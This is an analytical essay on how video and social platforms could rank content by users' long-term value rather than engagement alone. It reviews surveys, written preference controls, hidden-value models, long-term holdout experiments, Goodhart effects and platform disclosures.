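The question about returning helped considerably, and the other two made no significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a strength of their question. But the result could also mean that a worthwhile video doesn't make people more likely to return the next day. If so, retention is an incomplete measure of what makes a video worthwhile, and a company that chooses its survey by how well it predicts retention will discard the question that might have shown this.

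Answers to a survey question can predict very well whether viewers will return and still be useless for ranking. Someone who opens the app every morning out of habit may answer "very likely" after any video. Her answer predicts that she'll be back, but it doesn't help the platform decide what to show her. Bakhshi and colleagues' model included people's engagement over the past 28 days, which should account for much of this habit, though probably not all.

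The answers varied sensibly with the kind of video. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, people's intention to return correlated more strongly with worth than with interests (averages of 0.69 and 0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with worth (0.51). So the same question seems to measure different kinds of value for different kinds of video, which makes it versatile but hard to interpret.

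The researchers trained a simple model to predict the answers and used it to promote or demote videos in a 14-day A/B test. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about one extra session for every 3,300. Reports fell by 1.36 percent and "not interested" feedback by 2.6 percent. (The paper labels these changes as both percentages and percentage points, but a change in a count of sessions can only be a percentage.) The fall in complaints is more encouraging than the rise in sessions because the platform records a complaint only when someone objects to something.

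In an October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues (2025) argued that engagement signals fail to capture long-term satisfaction. In the published version, they argue more narrowly that these signals don't show whether a recommendation supports a future return. They also acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week test can't establish longer-run value, though the subtitle still includes the phrase "long-term user value".

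### Instructions in the user's own words

Written instructions let users ask for things the recommender has never shown them, instead of only reacting to its past choices in a survey. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary recommender could follow requests such as "I'd like thoughtful history videos" without running a large language model on every video.

They do the expensive work in advance. One language model writes thousands of requests that users might plausibly make, and another scores how well various items fit each request. The researchers then train two smaller models on 220,000 of these judgements, one for requests and one for items, and compare their outputs in the same way as the two-tower search at X. The system can process the items beforehand, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model. The estimate then enters the ranking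 as one more term:

score = usual score + weight × predicted fit with the request

The comparison takes so little compute that the system can also use the request when it retrieves items, instead of only reordering a feed that may contain nothing suitable.

Carroll and colleagues tried the method on films. The request "movies with a green ogre" returned *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. They also had 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, look for recommendations for eight minutes using written requests plus genre and decade filters, and for eight minutes using only the filters.

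| | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films already seen | 5% | 15% |

The first three differences and the last one are statistically significant. Several people valued being able to describe a mood that no genre covers, and one asked for films that he and his partner would both enjoy. But the participants were film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and nobody watched a film as part of the study. The study found no clear difference in "interested" clicks, but with only 19 people it could have missed an effect of written requests on engagement. The researchers gave the request 99.5 percent of the weight, so the system they tested was more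 like a search engine than a feed that balances what people say against what they do.

Meta has since brought simpler versions to its own apps. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics it has inferred for a user's Reels and lets her ask for more or less of each. In February 2026, Threads introduced "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post that starts with those words and describes what she wants to see, and the app adjusts her feed for three days. This suits someone who wants more basketball during the play-offs, but it is less suitable for the man avoiding poker, who would have to disclose his problem publicly and post again every three days.

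### Who uses the controls, and whether the feed obeys

The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues in *Long Term User Value* (2025) that platforms should treat preferences expressed through controls and settings, where available, as the most robust evidence of long-term value. But platforms lack this evidence for most users. Most platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of people use such controls, apart from following accounts. In 2022, between 1 and 10 percent of Twitter's users had opted out of its algorithmic feed.

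People who don't use a platform's controls aren't necessarily content. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35 percent kept them hidden when Meta had switched it on for them. Many people evidently leave settings as they find them, so neither figure measures their preferences. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as prompting people or making the controls easier to find.

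Even rarely used controls can improve the feed for people who never use them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. When it trained a model on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in its ranking, "worth your time" scores still rose by 3.3 percent. But some people report or block posts to hurt an opponent, so several platforms limit how much any one person's complaints count.

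People will also stop using a control that does nothing, and Carroll and colleagues cite 2023 research by Mozilla which found that existing controls are often ineffective. One reason may be that a viewer's request is only one more term in the value formula. In the first example, the quarrel scored 2.10 and the repair guide 1.29. If the viewer writes that she wants fewer quarrels and more repair guides, the recommender will still show her the quarrel first unless her request raises the guide's score relative to the quarrel's by more than 0.81 points.

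## Combining the measures into one ranking objective

A platform has to decide how much weight to give such a request, as it does for survey predictions, quality scores and forecasts of long-term value. It can do this in three main ways. It can add predicted value to its ranking formula as another term and choose a weight for it. It can look for the ranking that gives people the most value without losing too many of them. Or it can treat value as a hidden quantity, use likes, replies, complaints and survey answers as imperfect evidence of it, and rank by its best estimate.

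### One more term in the formula

Adding a term is the easiest change to make, and it is what Meta did with its survey of interests. In the invented example, let a survey model predict an 80 percent chance that the viewer would call the repair guide completely worth her time, and a 30 percent chance for the quarrel. The formula becomes

score = engagement score + w × P(worth her time)

The quarrel scores 0.81 points higher than the guide on engagement and 0.5 lower on the survey prediction, so the guide ranks higher once w is above 0.81/0.5 = 1.62. Engineers can raise w a little at a time without changing anything else in the system, running an A/B test at each step and setting w back to zero if something goes wrong.

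But a weight that works for short videos is too small for long ones. If the viewer would spend 10 minutes on a longer repair guide and 20 minutes on a longer quarrel, viewing time alone puts the quarrel six points ahead, and w would have to be about 12 to make up the difference. On short clips, a weight of 12 lets a difference of ten percentage points in the survey prediction offset two minutes of viewing. Predictions have a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, so many differences of that size are noise.

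The new term may also contain less new information than it seems to, because Meta's survey model takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs. In the extreme case, if the survey model computed only 0.2 + 2 × P(like), adding it at a weight of 1.7 would have the same effect on the ranking as raising the weight of a like from 1 to 4.4. That could still improve the ranking, since viewers' survey answers would have helped set the weight. But the model would need other information, such as a video's subject, to give different scores to two videos with the same P(like).

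Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find the weights that keep the most people coming back. A real formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, and a platform would need many large, long experiments to explore even a small part of the possible combinations. Ordinary user data gives more precise estimates, but unrecorded differences between users and between sessions bias them.

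Logs can also mislead because they cover only what the feed showed. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of post: high in both engagement and quality, high only in engagement, high only in quality, and low in both. Engagement and quality are unrelated across the full set, but a feed that ranks by both will drop the posts that are low in both. Of the remaining posts, all those with low engagement are high in quality, but only half of those with high engagement are. An analyst who looked only at these posts would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse. Participants in the workshop knew about this problem and still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict between engagement and quality, especially for posts about politics and health.

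### A floor under retention

A company that doesn't know what weight to choose may still know what it can't afford to lose. Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop paper, argues in *ranking by engagement* (2023) that this is long-run retention. Most listed platforms publish only one non-financial figure in their quarterly results, the number of active users, and he knows of none that publishes total engagement. The second design therefore treats retention as a limit:

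choose w to maximise value, subject to retention ≥ floor

The table gives invented results for five weights.

| Weight on predicted value | Value per person | Still visiting after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 110 | 60.4% |
| 4 | 117 | 60.0% |
| 8 | 121 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 122 | 57.5% |

A company that maximised retention would stop at a weight of 2. One that only wanted to keep retention at its present 60.0 percent would raise the weight to 4, which would give people another 7 points. Raising it from 4 to 8 would add 4 more points but lower retention by 0.8 percentage points.

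Mathematically, setting a floor on retention usually amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of value and retention, so this design also uses a weighted sum. But managers can argue sensibly about whether to accept 59.2 percent retention, while few people have an opinion on whether w should be 4 or 8. The value column has to include everyone the platform assigned to each ranking, even people who left. Otherwise a ranking that drove away its least satisfied users would seem to have raised value.

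The platform can't enforce the floor inside the formula, because the formula scores one video at a time and retention describes a person over months. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which companies set objectives. From highest to lowest, they are company goals, such as daily users or revenue; team goals, measured against a holdout over 6 to 12 months; criteria for launching a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks; and the terms in the ranking formula. A platform can therefore use both designs together by including predicted value in the formula and applying the floor at a higher level.

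A floor checked after two weeks can block a change that would have raised retention after two years, as removing clickbait eventually did at Facebook. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024) for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will turn out well in two years. He said many choose the short-term benefit because it is more convenient.

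A floor also protects the company when the viewer would be better off leaving. Anwar and colleagues compare someone who would otherwise be doomscrolling with a student who is putting off exam revision. They recommend showing the first person the most valuable content that is still engaging enough to keep her, and helping the student get off the platform. A floor on average retention allows the platform to help the student leave if other people come back more often, but a floor for each user would rule this out.

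### Using one trusted signal to interpret the rest

Both designs need a prediction of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimate it from behaviour the platform already records. They studied notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to people's phones, such as news that several accounts had liked a tweet. Users could press "see less often" on a notification. Few did, but the researchers assumed that nobody presses the button on something they value. They call this signal an anchor and use it to estimate what clicks, replies and other actions indicate about value.

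The method has four steps:

1. Choose the anchor and state how likely it is that someone values an item after using it. Here the answer is zero.
2. Draw a diagram of which actions depend on which. For example, nobody can reply to a tweet before opening it.
3. Estimate how often people open notifications they value and notifications they don't.
4. Work out how often the anchor appears on items people don't value, and use that rate to estimate how much value lies behind each other action.

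In an invented example, people value 500 of 1,000 notifications. They click on 300 of the 1,000, reply to 60 and press "see less often" on 50. All 50 presses must fall on the 500 notifications they didn't value, so people press on one in ten of those. If 4 of the 60 replies came with a press, that rate implies that 40 replies went to notifications people didn't value. The other 20 replies, or 33 percent of the 60, went to notifications they did value.

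The same calculation fails for clicks. If 40 of the 50 presses came after a click, it implies 400 clicks on notifications people didn't value, when there were only 300 clicks. The estimated chance that someone valued a notification she clicked on is then −33 percent. Milli and colleagues got impossible figures like this for most actions with their simplest model, including −119 percent for clicks. People often open a notification to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it, so clicks and presses are correlated for reasons unrelated to value.

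The researchers therefore let the chance of a press depend on whether someone had opened the notification. To estimate how often people open notifications they don't value, they used ones that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that nobody valued them. If people click on 20 percent of random notifications, then 100 of the 300 clicks in the example went to notifications they didn't value, and the other 200, or 67 percent, went to ones they did. The 40 presses come from those 100 clicks, a rate of 40 percent. At that rate, the 4 replies with a press imply 10 replies to notifications people didn't value, so the other 50 of the 60 replies, or 83 percent, went to ones they did.

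Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users, assuming that people valued half of the notifications the algorithm had chosen. The table shows the estimated chance that someone valued a notification, given each action.

| Action | Without the link from opening to pressing | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on it in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Watches the video | 25% | 77% |
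| Follows a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replies | 57% | 93% |
| Likes | 67% | 95% |
| Retweets | 72% | 96% |
| Looks for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |
| Quotes the tweet | 100% | 100% |

The order of the actions looks sensible with the link, but without it most actions would count as evidence against value, since people start from 50 percent. The model can also account for combinations of actions, which a weighted sum can't. For example, a long stay in the app implies a 91 percent chance of value if the user opened a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64 percent if they clicked inside the app, where they already were.

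These figures give a reply slightly less weight than a like, whereas X's formula of August 2026 gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. Even the lower weight may be too high. The method assumes that when someone opens a notification she doesn't value, she is equally likely to press "see less often" whether or not she replied. This is probably false for people who reply to keep an argument going, since they may not value the tweet but don't want to see fewer like it either. The 100 percent figure for quotes implies that nobody in the data both quoted a tweet and pressed the button, though people often quote tweets to mock them.

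The anchor largely determines what "value" means. Someone who watches a quarrel to the end and regrets it may never ask to see less of it, so the model would treat her long viewing as strong evidence of value. A platform could instead use a survey answer about time well spent as its anchor, if it could account for people who don't answer. Milli and colleagues rejected the like as an anchor because people also use likes to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

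There is little evidence so far that the method works. The researchers checked whether their estimates followed a plausible order, but they had revised the diagram after an earlier version gave an implausible one. They didn't compare the estimates with survey answers, although they recommend doing so. They also warn that the random notifications give only a rough estimate. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, people would click more on its choices whether or not they valued them.

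### Allowing for length and habit

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer hidden-value model for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The model splits each prediction into two parts. A baseline uses the video's length, the viewer's usual habits and the circumstances of the session to predict how the viewer will respond. The second part explains whatever the baseline can't.

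Suppose a viewer finishes 80 percent of ten-second videos and 20 percent of one-minute videos. The system predicts an 80 percent chance that she will finish a ten-second joke and a 50 percent chance that she will finish a one-minute recipe. A feed that ranked by completion would show the joke, but the recipe is the better choice when each video is compared with her usual odds for its length. Her odds of finishing the joke are no higher than usual, while her odds of finishing the recipe are 1 to 1, four times her usual 1 to 4 for one-minute videos.

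The second part consists of three hidden numbers: how much the viewer will watch, how likely she is to respond actively, and whether her response would be favourable. Survey answers and negative feedback help show which end of the third scale is favourable. YouTube ranks videos by the first and third numbers. It leaves out the second because being likely to respond isn't evidence that she likes the video. This ranking should handle angry replies better than a formula that rewards every reply.

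In three separately trained versions, videos that people liked and videos that drew explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the third number, so the scale seems to be stable. In A/B tests, what Chang and colleagues call a primary viewer enjoyment metric rose by 2.67 percent, with no significant harm to the measures YouTube was guarding. They state in a footnote that "value" in their model doesn't mean long-term value to the user. How much people watch also still counts in the final score, so a video of a quarrel would score higher if it held people for longer than most videos of its length.

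### Enrichment, temptation and the phone game

An estimate of a video's value is not enough to decide whether to recommend it, because the viewer may turn it down for something worse. In Anwar and colleagues' model, with u for enrichment (the benefit) and v for temptation (the immediate appeal), let her pick whatever has the highest score on 0.3u + 0.7v from these options:

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score |
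|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Series | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Clip | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Phone game, off the platform | 1 | 7 | 5.2 |

If the platform offers only the documentary, she plays the game and gets 1. If it offers all three videos, she watches the clip and gets 2. If it offers only the series, she watches it and gets 6, the most the platform can achieve. Adding an option can therefore make her worse off, which could not happen if she always picked what was best for her.

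On a real evening the platform doesn't know what else she could be doing. Anwar and colleagues prove a theorem for a platform that knows everything in the model except which outside alternative will be available each time. The best policy is then "locally greedy", meaning that at each step the platform recommends the video with the highest expected enrichment for that step alone. When the enrichment of her alternatives is unrelated to how strongly they attract her, this is

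P(she picks it) × u + P(she doesn't) × average enrichment of her alternatives

The proof pairs the possible outcomes of the greedy policy with those of any policy that starts with a different video, and shows that the greedy policy does at least as well on average. Planning ahead gains nothing because, in the model, today's choice only removes the watched video from the list and leaves the viewer's tastes and alternatives unchanged. A history series that made her curious about documentaries or a clip that strengthened a habit would break this assumption.

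The answer depends heavily on the alternatives. If their choice scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the three videos compare as follows:

| Recommended video | Chance she picks it | Expected enrichment, alternatives worth 2 | Expected enrichment, alternatives worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 27% | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Series | 84% | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Clip | 97% | 2.0 | 2.2 |

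The platform should recommend the series when her alternatives are poor and the documentary when they are good. The main reason to recommend the documentary is that she will probably turn it down and do something else, which an engagement-based formula would never count in a video's favor.

The platform needs both choices and ratings to estimate enrichment (u) and temptation (v). In the model, ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do. If ratings follow 0.8u + 0.2v, the documentary's rating is 8.4 and its choice score is 4.4. Only u = 10 and v = 2 fit both numbers. If people rated and chose in the same way, the two equations would be identical and the platform couldn't separate enrichment from temptation.

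In practice the platform observes choices rather than scores, so it has to estimate both the scores and the weights. The researchers represent each user and each video by two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation. They adjust these numbers to predict ratings accurately and to score the option a user chose above those she passed over. The platform must know when she left, but not what she left for. It uses brief surveys to learn the average enrichment of her alternatives, and the method assumes that their enrichment is unrelated to how attractive they are. That assumption is doubtful for alternatives such as phone games, which are attractive for much the same reasons that they are a poor use of time.

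Anwar and colleagues first tested the policy on 1,000 simulated users, and it beat four simpler ones. When the platform's videos were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings, because it kept people away from the worse alternatives. This supports using engagement signals, but the argument fails when the alternatives are more enriching than the videos, because a tempting feed then keeps people away from those better alternatives.

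The researchers also used MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films anyone was offered, so they simulated the offers and choices. They treated ratings as pure enrichment and counted films outside their sample as off-platform alternatives. They fitted their model to this data and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, treating the fitted model as the truth. Their policy gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

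No real user received a recommendation in this experiment, although the paper describes the result as proof that the method works for "real items by real users". The simulated viewers behaved as the model assumes, which gave the policy built on that model a large advantage. The simulations with invented users also offered 15 items at a time, although the theorem is about choosing one. The results are a good reason to try the policy on a real platform, where viewers could behave differently.

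### What people at the platforms concluded

Cunningham and colleagues' paper draws on an eight-hour workshop with 18 people, most of whom knew the results of their companies' unpublished experiments. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than a mostly chronological feed, even over months or years. At Twitter, for example, a group that had kept the chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. But the ranked feeds in these comparisons also used many other signals, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to predicted engagement.

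Participants also agreed that platforms can raise retention further by adding other signals, such as "quality" scores and predicted survey answers. A quality score here rates the post itself, regardless of who sees it, for example on how likely it is to be clickbait. Several platforms had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other platforms hadn't. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

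They also advised against treating all engagement alike. Actions that take effort or show a purpose, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to be better signs that someone will return. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that saves on Pinterest were a more reliable sign of regular use than clicks.

The right weights also depend on the subject. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them, and two other platforms at the workshop had special weights for political or health content. Approval from people who usually disagree was another useful sign. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

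Cunningham and colleagues considered wider use of item-level surveys and better quality scores the most promising next steps. Pinterest promoted the same work as a "field guide", produced with the University of California, Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the guide covers retention, emotional well-being and the use of generative AI to rate content, and is intended to inform platforms rather than tell them what to do. The summary that Social Media Today quotes from the guide appears word for word in the paper's abstract, so the guide shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

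The earlier stages of Pinterest's system mostly predict actions such as saves, and a later stage chooses the best mix for the whole feed, according to Social Media Today. A formula for single posts leaves out that later step, even though a viewer might find each of ten repair guides worth her time and still not want all ten in a row.

Companies have since published some of the evidence that was missing in 2024, but the effects on retention are small, as they were for Meta's question about coming back. *DrEM* (2026) describes a method for combining noisy predictions of what people want. Its developers added the method to two existing rankers on a short-video platform, one of which was the survey-trained ranker that Li and colleagues had built. Retention rose by 0.017 and 0.020 percent. With the other ranker, follows rose by 1.2 percent and comments by 1.4 percent, so a team that looked only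 at those measures would have thought the effect was much larger.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) addresses bias in the satisfaction labels that such rankers learn from, and reports gains on every measure after a seven-day test with the same two rankers. Both papers list time spent in the app, likes and follows among their "user satisfaction metrics". Neither includes survey answers, which Li and colleagues had reported for the original ranker. The gains could therefore come from people using the app more without being happier with it.

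## Testing whether the new objective serves viewers

To test whether a new objective serves viewers, a team has to judge the ranking by evidence it didn't use to build the ranking. If the team trains a model to predict survey answers and ranks by those predictions, a rise in the average prediction shows only that the code works.

### Writing the plan first

A large platform tracks hundreds of metrics. If a change had no effect on 200 of them, about ten would still show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level by chance, and about five of those would look like improvements. A team that decides which metrics matter after seeing the results will nearly always find an apparent improvement. It should therefore write down before the test what it expects viewers to gain, how large the gain has to be, and what harm would stop the launch.

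Suppose a video platform wants to add predicted answers to "Was this video worth your time?" to its formula. Its plan could be:

1. Three weeks after a visit, the platform asks people whether they would still choose to have spent the time that way. It expects the share who say yes to rise from 60 to at least 62 percent.
2. At least 60 percent of people must still be visiting after six months, and neither under-18s nor the heaviest 1 percent of users may become less likely to say yes.
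3. An A/B test runs for four weeks to catch faults and large harms.
4. If it finds none, most users get the new ranking, while a random holdout keeps the old one for 12 months.
5. The platform then compares fresh answers from both groups and decides whether to keep the change.

To get fresh answers, the platform surveys a random sample of viewers in both groups and keeps their answers out of the training data. Asking a different question from the one the model was trained on also helps, because a model can learn the quirks of a particular wording. The platform can also measure outcomes other than opinions, such as whether viewers set themselves a time limit. It also has to survey people who have stopped visiting, by email if necessary.

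By the earlier approximation, detecting a rise from 60 to 62 percent takes 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 9,600 answers per group. If everyone is equally likely to answer, only 96 of these come from the heaviest 1 percent of users, which is enough to detect a change of 20 points but not one of 5. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 specialists for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, therefore recommends including extra people from the heaviest 1 or 0.1 percent of users and from groups at particular risk, such as minors. Detecting a 5-point fall among the heaviest users would take about 1,500 answers from them per group.

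### What Google learned from its advertisements

Google studied the ads on its search page and found that short tests can be badly misleading. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that people who see many poor ads come to click less on all ads, which the researchers call ads blindness, while people who see good ads come to click more. These changes take months, so a test lasting a few days misses most of them.

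Suppose a search page shows two ads and people click on each one 5 percent of the time, so the page gets 10 ad clicks per 100 searches. Adding a third ad immediately raises this to 15. Over the following months, people find that the ads are seldom useful and click on each one only 3 percent of the time. The page now gets 9 clicks per 100 searches, fewer than with two ads.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve:

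change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets the speed of learning. If τ is 30 days, a fifth of the change has happened after a week and 95 percent after three months. A one-week test of the third ad would report over 40 percent more clicks.

Running the test for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. The immediate effect of a third ad also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and this variation can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to adjust for this with a model, so they instead showed both groups the same page when the test ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. In the example, if everyone goes back to two ads, people who had been seeing three make 6 clicks per 100 searches and the others make 10.

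That result is available only after the test ends. To track the learning during the test, the researchers also showed the new page each day to a new random group of people who had otherwise been seeing the old page. This group and the long-term group saw the same page that day, so any difference in their clicks reflected what they had seen before.

The long-term studies usually lasted about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term*, which Hohnhold and colleagues summarise, reports that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that both users and the business benefited. A team that judged the cut by first-week revenue would probably have rejected it.

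A video platform can use the same design, but to measure what viewers have learned, it would have to show both groups the same videos, selected without using their viewing histories. After six months on different rankings, those histories would differ, so a personalised system would recommend different videos to the two groups even if it ranked by the same formula. If viewers have learned to trust recommendations under the new ranking, they should be more willing than the other group to try an unfamiliar video.

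### Keeping a holdout honest

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to start a new holdout group of users every year and keep it on a frozen copy of the platform's design for at least 12 months. The group would receive only changes that prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would compare the group with other users on retention after one, six and 12 months, survey answers, and measures of harms or benefits such as conflict and well-being.

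Even when its design is frozen, a model that predicts relevance gets worse unless the platform keeps retraining it on new videos. If the platform retrains only the new system, the old one gets worse and the new one appears to be improving. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both.

A yearly holdout measures the combined effect of everything the company changed that year, possibly hundreds of updates, so it can show that viewers are worse off without showing why. A team testing a new objective therefore needs a separate holdout in which only the objective differs. Yearly holdouts also compare the new feed only with the existing one, so if both keep people up too late, the test won't reveal the problem. Twitter avoided this by keeping some users on the chronological feed starting in 2016, but the longer such a group lasts, the less its feed resembles anything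 the company might offer instead.

### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Predicted satisfaction can rise without viewers being more satisfied, even if nobody tries to game the measure. Suppose a viewer has a 50 percent chance of being satisfied with each of 20 videos, and the model's predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the platform always shows her the video with the highest prediction, that prediction will average about 69 percent because the platform is selecting the largest overestimate. She will still be satisfied only half the time. With 1,000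 videos to choose from, the highest prediction averages 82 percent. So if predicted satisfaction rises in an A/B test but satisfaction in viewers' fresh answers doesn't, the ranking is probably favoring videos that the model overrates.

Creators can also learn to make videos that score well on the measure without satisfying viewers. Suppose the model predicts 70 percent satisfaction both for carefully made videos, which actually satisfy 90 percent of viewers, and for dull videos with a thrilling ending, which satisfy 50 percent. If there are equal numbers of each, the prediction is right on average. But if the dull videos are cheaper to make and creators produce them until they are 90 percent of the total, actual satisfaction falls to 54 percent while the model still predicts 70. Facebook's staff described publishers responding in a similar way, shifting their posts towards outrage when the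 company began rewarding comments and reshares.

An A/B test is unlikely to detect a fall in satisfaction caused by creators adapting to the new ranking. While only 1 percent of viewers have the new ranking, it barely affects creators' incomes, so they have little reason to adapt. They do adapt after the launch, but the holdout group, which keeps the old ranking, draws on the same catalogue and gets many of the same videos. Satisfaction can then fall in both groups while the difference between them stays the same.

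The platform has to look for a decline over time instead. It can check whether videos made since the launch get worse answers from viewers, in newly collected responses, than older videos with the same predicted score. It could also launch the ranking in one language first, since creators working in other languages would have little reason to change their videos.

Fresh answers can also become a target, for example if a team's bonuses depend on them. The answers are harder to game if the questions change occasionally or an outside body asks its own.

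### Gains for most viewers and losses for a few

A ranking can raise average satisfaction while leaving some viewers much worse off. Suppose a platform has 900 ordinary users who each watch 10 videos a week and 100 heavy users who each watch 90.

| | Ordinary users | Heavy users | Average per person | Average per viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time worth spending, old ranking | 60% | 50% | 59% | 55% |
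| Time worth spending, new ranking | 64% | 38% | 61.4% | 51% |

The average per person rises by more than the 2 points the plan required, so a team that reported only that average would launch the change. But heavy users are 12 points worse off, and because they account for half of all viewing, the average per viewing falls.

The same can happen to teenagers, who make up a small part of most platforms' audiences. If a change kept them watching past midnight on school nights, the average across all ages would barely move. The team has to name such groups in advance and decide whether a loss for one would block the launch or lead to a different ranking for that group. It also has to survey enough members of each group.

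### When viewers gain and the company loses

A company may reject a change that clearly benefits viewers if it costs the company money. Bergen reports that YouTube engineers used a loose rule for changes that raised valued watchtime but lowered total watch time. Executives would approve a change that improved satisfaction by, say, 1 percent, as long as total watch time didn't fall by more than about 0.2 percent. A spokesperson told him the company had no "hard and fast rules" for this.

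If the rule worked as Bergen describes, it limited how much watch time each change could lose, but not the total loss. Ten changes that each gained 1 percent in satisfaction and lost 0.2 percent of watch time would together gain about 10 percent and lose 2 percent. A single change that gained 5 percent and lost 1 percent would fail, but five small changes with the same combined effect would pass. The rule therefore favours small adjustments over redesigns. It would also count against videos that help people watch less.

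Facebook faced the same conflict in 2020. That November, the New York Times reported that the company had trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and had tested demoting them. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and approved a weaker demotion, which left more of these posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits. The drop in visits might have been temporary, or it might have lasted because some people preferred to visit less. To find out which, Facebook would have needed to keep the stronger version running for a group of users and ask them about it.

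Companies still mostly present longer use as success when they report to investors. According to Digital Trends, Meta said on its second-quarter earnings call in July 2026 that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, and credited new AI-powered recommendations. Its largest single update to the ranking of Reels had raised sessions by 0.15 percent. Raising sessions by 10 percent would take more than 60 updates of that size, so other changes or longer sessions must account for much of the growth in time. In 2018, by contrast, the company presented a fall in time spent as a sign of its good intentions.

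Like the earlier figure, the new one doesn't show whether users are better off. Meta's survey of interests suggests that people like the videos Meta now recommends more than the old ones, so they may have good reason to watch for longer. They could also be staying longer on impulse. To distinguish these explanations, Meta could publish new survey answers about whether users' time was well spent, alongside the minutes they spent.

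Defenders of the platforms reply that satisfying users does not conflict with business interests in the long run, because satisfied users stay longer. Google's experience with mobile ads is good evidence that a company can earn more by annoying people less. Facebook's clickbait test and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also support this view, though the benefits of quality took months or years to appear. I am therefore skeptical of any company that rejects a better ranking because of two weeks of poor results.

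But these cases don't show that improving quality always raises revenue. Google's users could skip the ads and still get their search results, whereas a video platform loses advertising when a viewer leaves to do something better. If a new ranking reduces time per user by 5 percent, a platform that earns the same amount per minute needs 5.3 percent more active users to keep its revenue level. The published retention gains for the short-video rankers in the last section were around 0.02 percent, which could offset only a very small loss of viewing time.

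A company can decide before the test how much revenue it will give up for a given gain. If it decides afterwards, some manager will usually need to oppose the change to meet a quarterly target.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't run a platform's experiments, but they could learn a lot from better disclosures. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to explain how they recommend content. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed these explanations in early 2025, only TikTok and Snap gave any information about the relative weight of different signals, and both said that engagement counted most. No platform disclosed how it judged the teams that build its recommender. X has since published its weights.

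Raw weights can be misleading. In the invented formula from the first section, viewing time may look unimportant because a second counts for only 0.01. Moehring and colleagues would have platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the prediction it applies to:

| Prediction | Raw weight | Standard deviation (invented) | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
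| Share | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Viewing time | 0.01 | 60 seconds | 0.60 |

Viewing time actually has 15 times as much influence as a share. The adjustment also prevents a platform from hiding this by changing units. If the formula used minutes, the raw weight would be 0.6 and the standard deviation 1, so the adjusted weight would still be 0.6. To protect trade secrets, Moehring and colleagues would let companies publish only each weight's quartile.

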